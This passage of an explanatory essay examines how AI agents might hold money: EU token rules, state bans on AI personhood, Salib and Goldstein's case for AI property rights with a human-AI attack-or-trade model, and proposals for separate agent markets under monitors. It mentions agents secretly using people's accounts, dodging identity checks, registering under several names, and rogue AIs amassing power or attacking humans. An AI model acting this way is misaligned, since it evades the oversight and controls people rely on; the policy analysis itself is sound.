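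MiCA normally requires anyone offering a token to the public to publish a disclosure document, or white paper. Article 4, as published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, exempts several kinds of offer, including offers of tokens that give access to a service already in operation and tokens that holders can use only with a limited network of merchants under contract to the offeror. An issuer loses these exemptions if it announces that it will seek to have the token traded on an exchange. The exemptions also don't apply to tokens that aim for a stable value by reference to something else, which might include ClawCoin because it tracks an index of compute prices.

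Under both systems, a credit that only its issuer accepts can avoid much of the regulation, but an agent can pay few others with it. Wider acceptance makes the credit more useful as money but brings in the identity checks the agent was trying to avoid. An issuer that wants to avoid those checks therefore has a good reason to keep its credits from circulating.

### Keeping agents out, or waiting

Sponsors of laws against AI personhood have mostly talked about responsibility, human uniqueness and marriage rather than money. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that Oklahoma's House passed one of these bills by 94 to 2 in March 2026. According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, argues that an AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies must not be able to blame AI for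 accidents.

Two law professors who spoke to SAN shared the worry about liability. One of them, Sital Kalantry, said that if a self-driving car were legally a person, someone it injured might be unable to hold the manufacturer responsible. Liebman, who is very critical of the laws, also acknowledged that AI personhood could protect people from liability for what they create.

This is a good reason to keep companies liable, but it doesn't require closing accounts to agents. A law could let an agent use an account and still make its operator pay for any harm. A better argument for financial exclusion is that money would make a dangerous agent more powerful. But exclusion also denies harmless agents a useful service, while some dangerous ones secretly use people's accounts. The personhood laws are also hard to correct. The Regulatory Review found that none has an expiry date or a procedure for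 scientific review, and it suggests that legislators should have to renew such laws after ten years.

AI Frontiers favors leaving the question of AI legal status open while researchers test limited forms of it on a small scale. It doesn't support legal personhood for today's language models. It concedes that property rights could help a rogue agent gather wealth, although a sufficiently powerful one might do so without them. To reduce that risk, it suggests narrower bans, such as one on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. One can therefore oppose the personhood laws and still support financial exclusion.

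Waiting also has drawbacks. Banks will meanwhile set the rules to suit themselves, and anyone an agent harms may not know whom to sue. Companies may also come to depend on arrangements that legislators later want to forbid.

### Property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein would go much further and let AI systems make contracts, own property (including currency) and sue for harm. Their main reason is human safety. In their model, humans and AIs can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

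Enforceable contracts add the option to trade repeatedly, with each side earning 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if the discount is too large, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, so attacking a peaceful partner is still worth more. Trade is worth more only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. Two sides that trade hundreds of times a day could easily meet that condition, but two that sign one contract a month probably couldn't. Salib and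 Goldstein also accept that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal would weaken the incentive to use substitutes, because an agent with a lawful account would have less need to hide. It would also have something to lose, since a court can't fine an AI that owns nothing but could take money from one with savings or bar it from certain kinds of business. They would attach duties to the rights, such as disclosing information to regulators and not spending money on weapons or political influence. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, to improve their own capabilities or to have comprehensive privacy.

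The greatest risk is that an AI might use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer gained from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but argue that rights are more likely to prevent a conflict than to make one worse. Their argument also requires human labour or resources to remain worth buying. They expect people could keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AIs were better at everything, because an AI's time might be more valuable elsewhere. The argument could fail if people and AIs competed for something scarce that people need to live, such as energy.

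The economic version of their case, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, acknowledges another drawback. AIs would take a share of resources in return for faster growth. If they took half, people would have less than they would without AI rights until total output was double what it would otherwise have been. If growth were 5% a year with AI rights and 3% without, that would take about 36 years. To limit inequality, the article proposes taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs hold them.

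Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights as soon as AIs can reliably use them to their own benefit. They note that today's systems sometimes make foolish bargains and cite a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

### Separate markets with controlled links

*Virtual Agent Economies*, whose authors mostly work at Google DeepMind, proposes letting agents trade in markets that are partly separate from the human economy. Agents could have their own currencies, with some human oversight of exchanges between these and ordinary money. The separation is meant to stop a crash among fast-moving agents from spreading to the human economy. Automated trading is thought to have caused a crash of this kind in 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed.

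Some substitutes could be community currencies tied to shared computing capacity. A town or a group of researchers might issue credits for time on its machines and let members' agents trade them. To keep the benefits within the group, it could ban members from exchanging credits for other money, or let them exchange only a small amount. Automated monitors could pause suspicious transactions and send the hardest cases to human reviewers.

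Such limits would create some of the same incentives as currency controls. Suppose a community redeems its credits for $1 each, but only 50 a month per member. An agent that has earned 200 credits and needs dollars could sell some at 80 cents to a member that hasn't used its allowance, and the buyer would make 20 cents on each one it redeemed. An agent could get several allowances by registering under several names, so the community would also have to check identities.

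The paper accepts that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents need to deal with people and ordinary businesses. It adds that no single organisation controls how separate the markets are, since that depends on what everybody else allows. An agent that can already pay in stablecoins would have no reason to switch to a currency it could hardly convert, unless that currency bought something it couldn't get elsewhere, such as cheap time on the community's machines.
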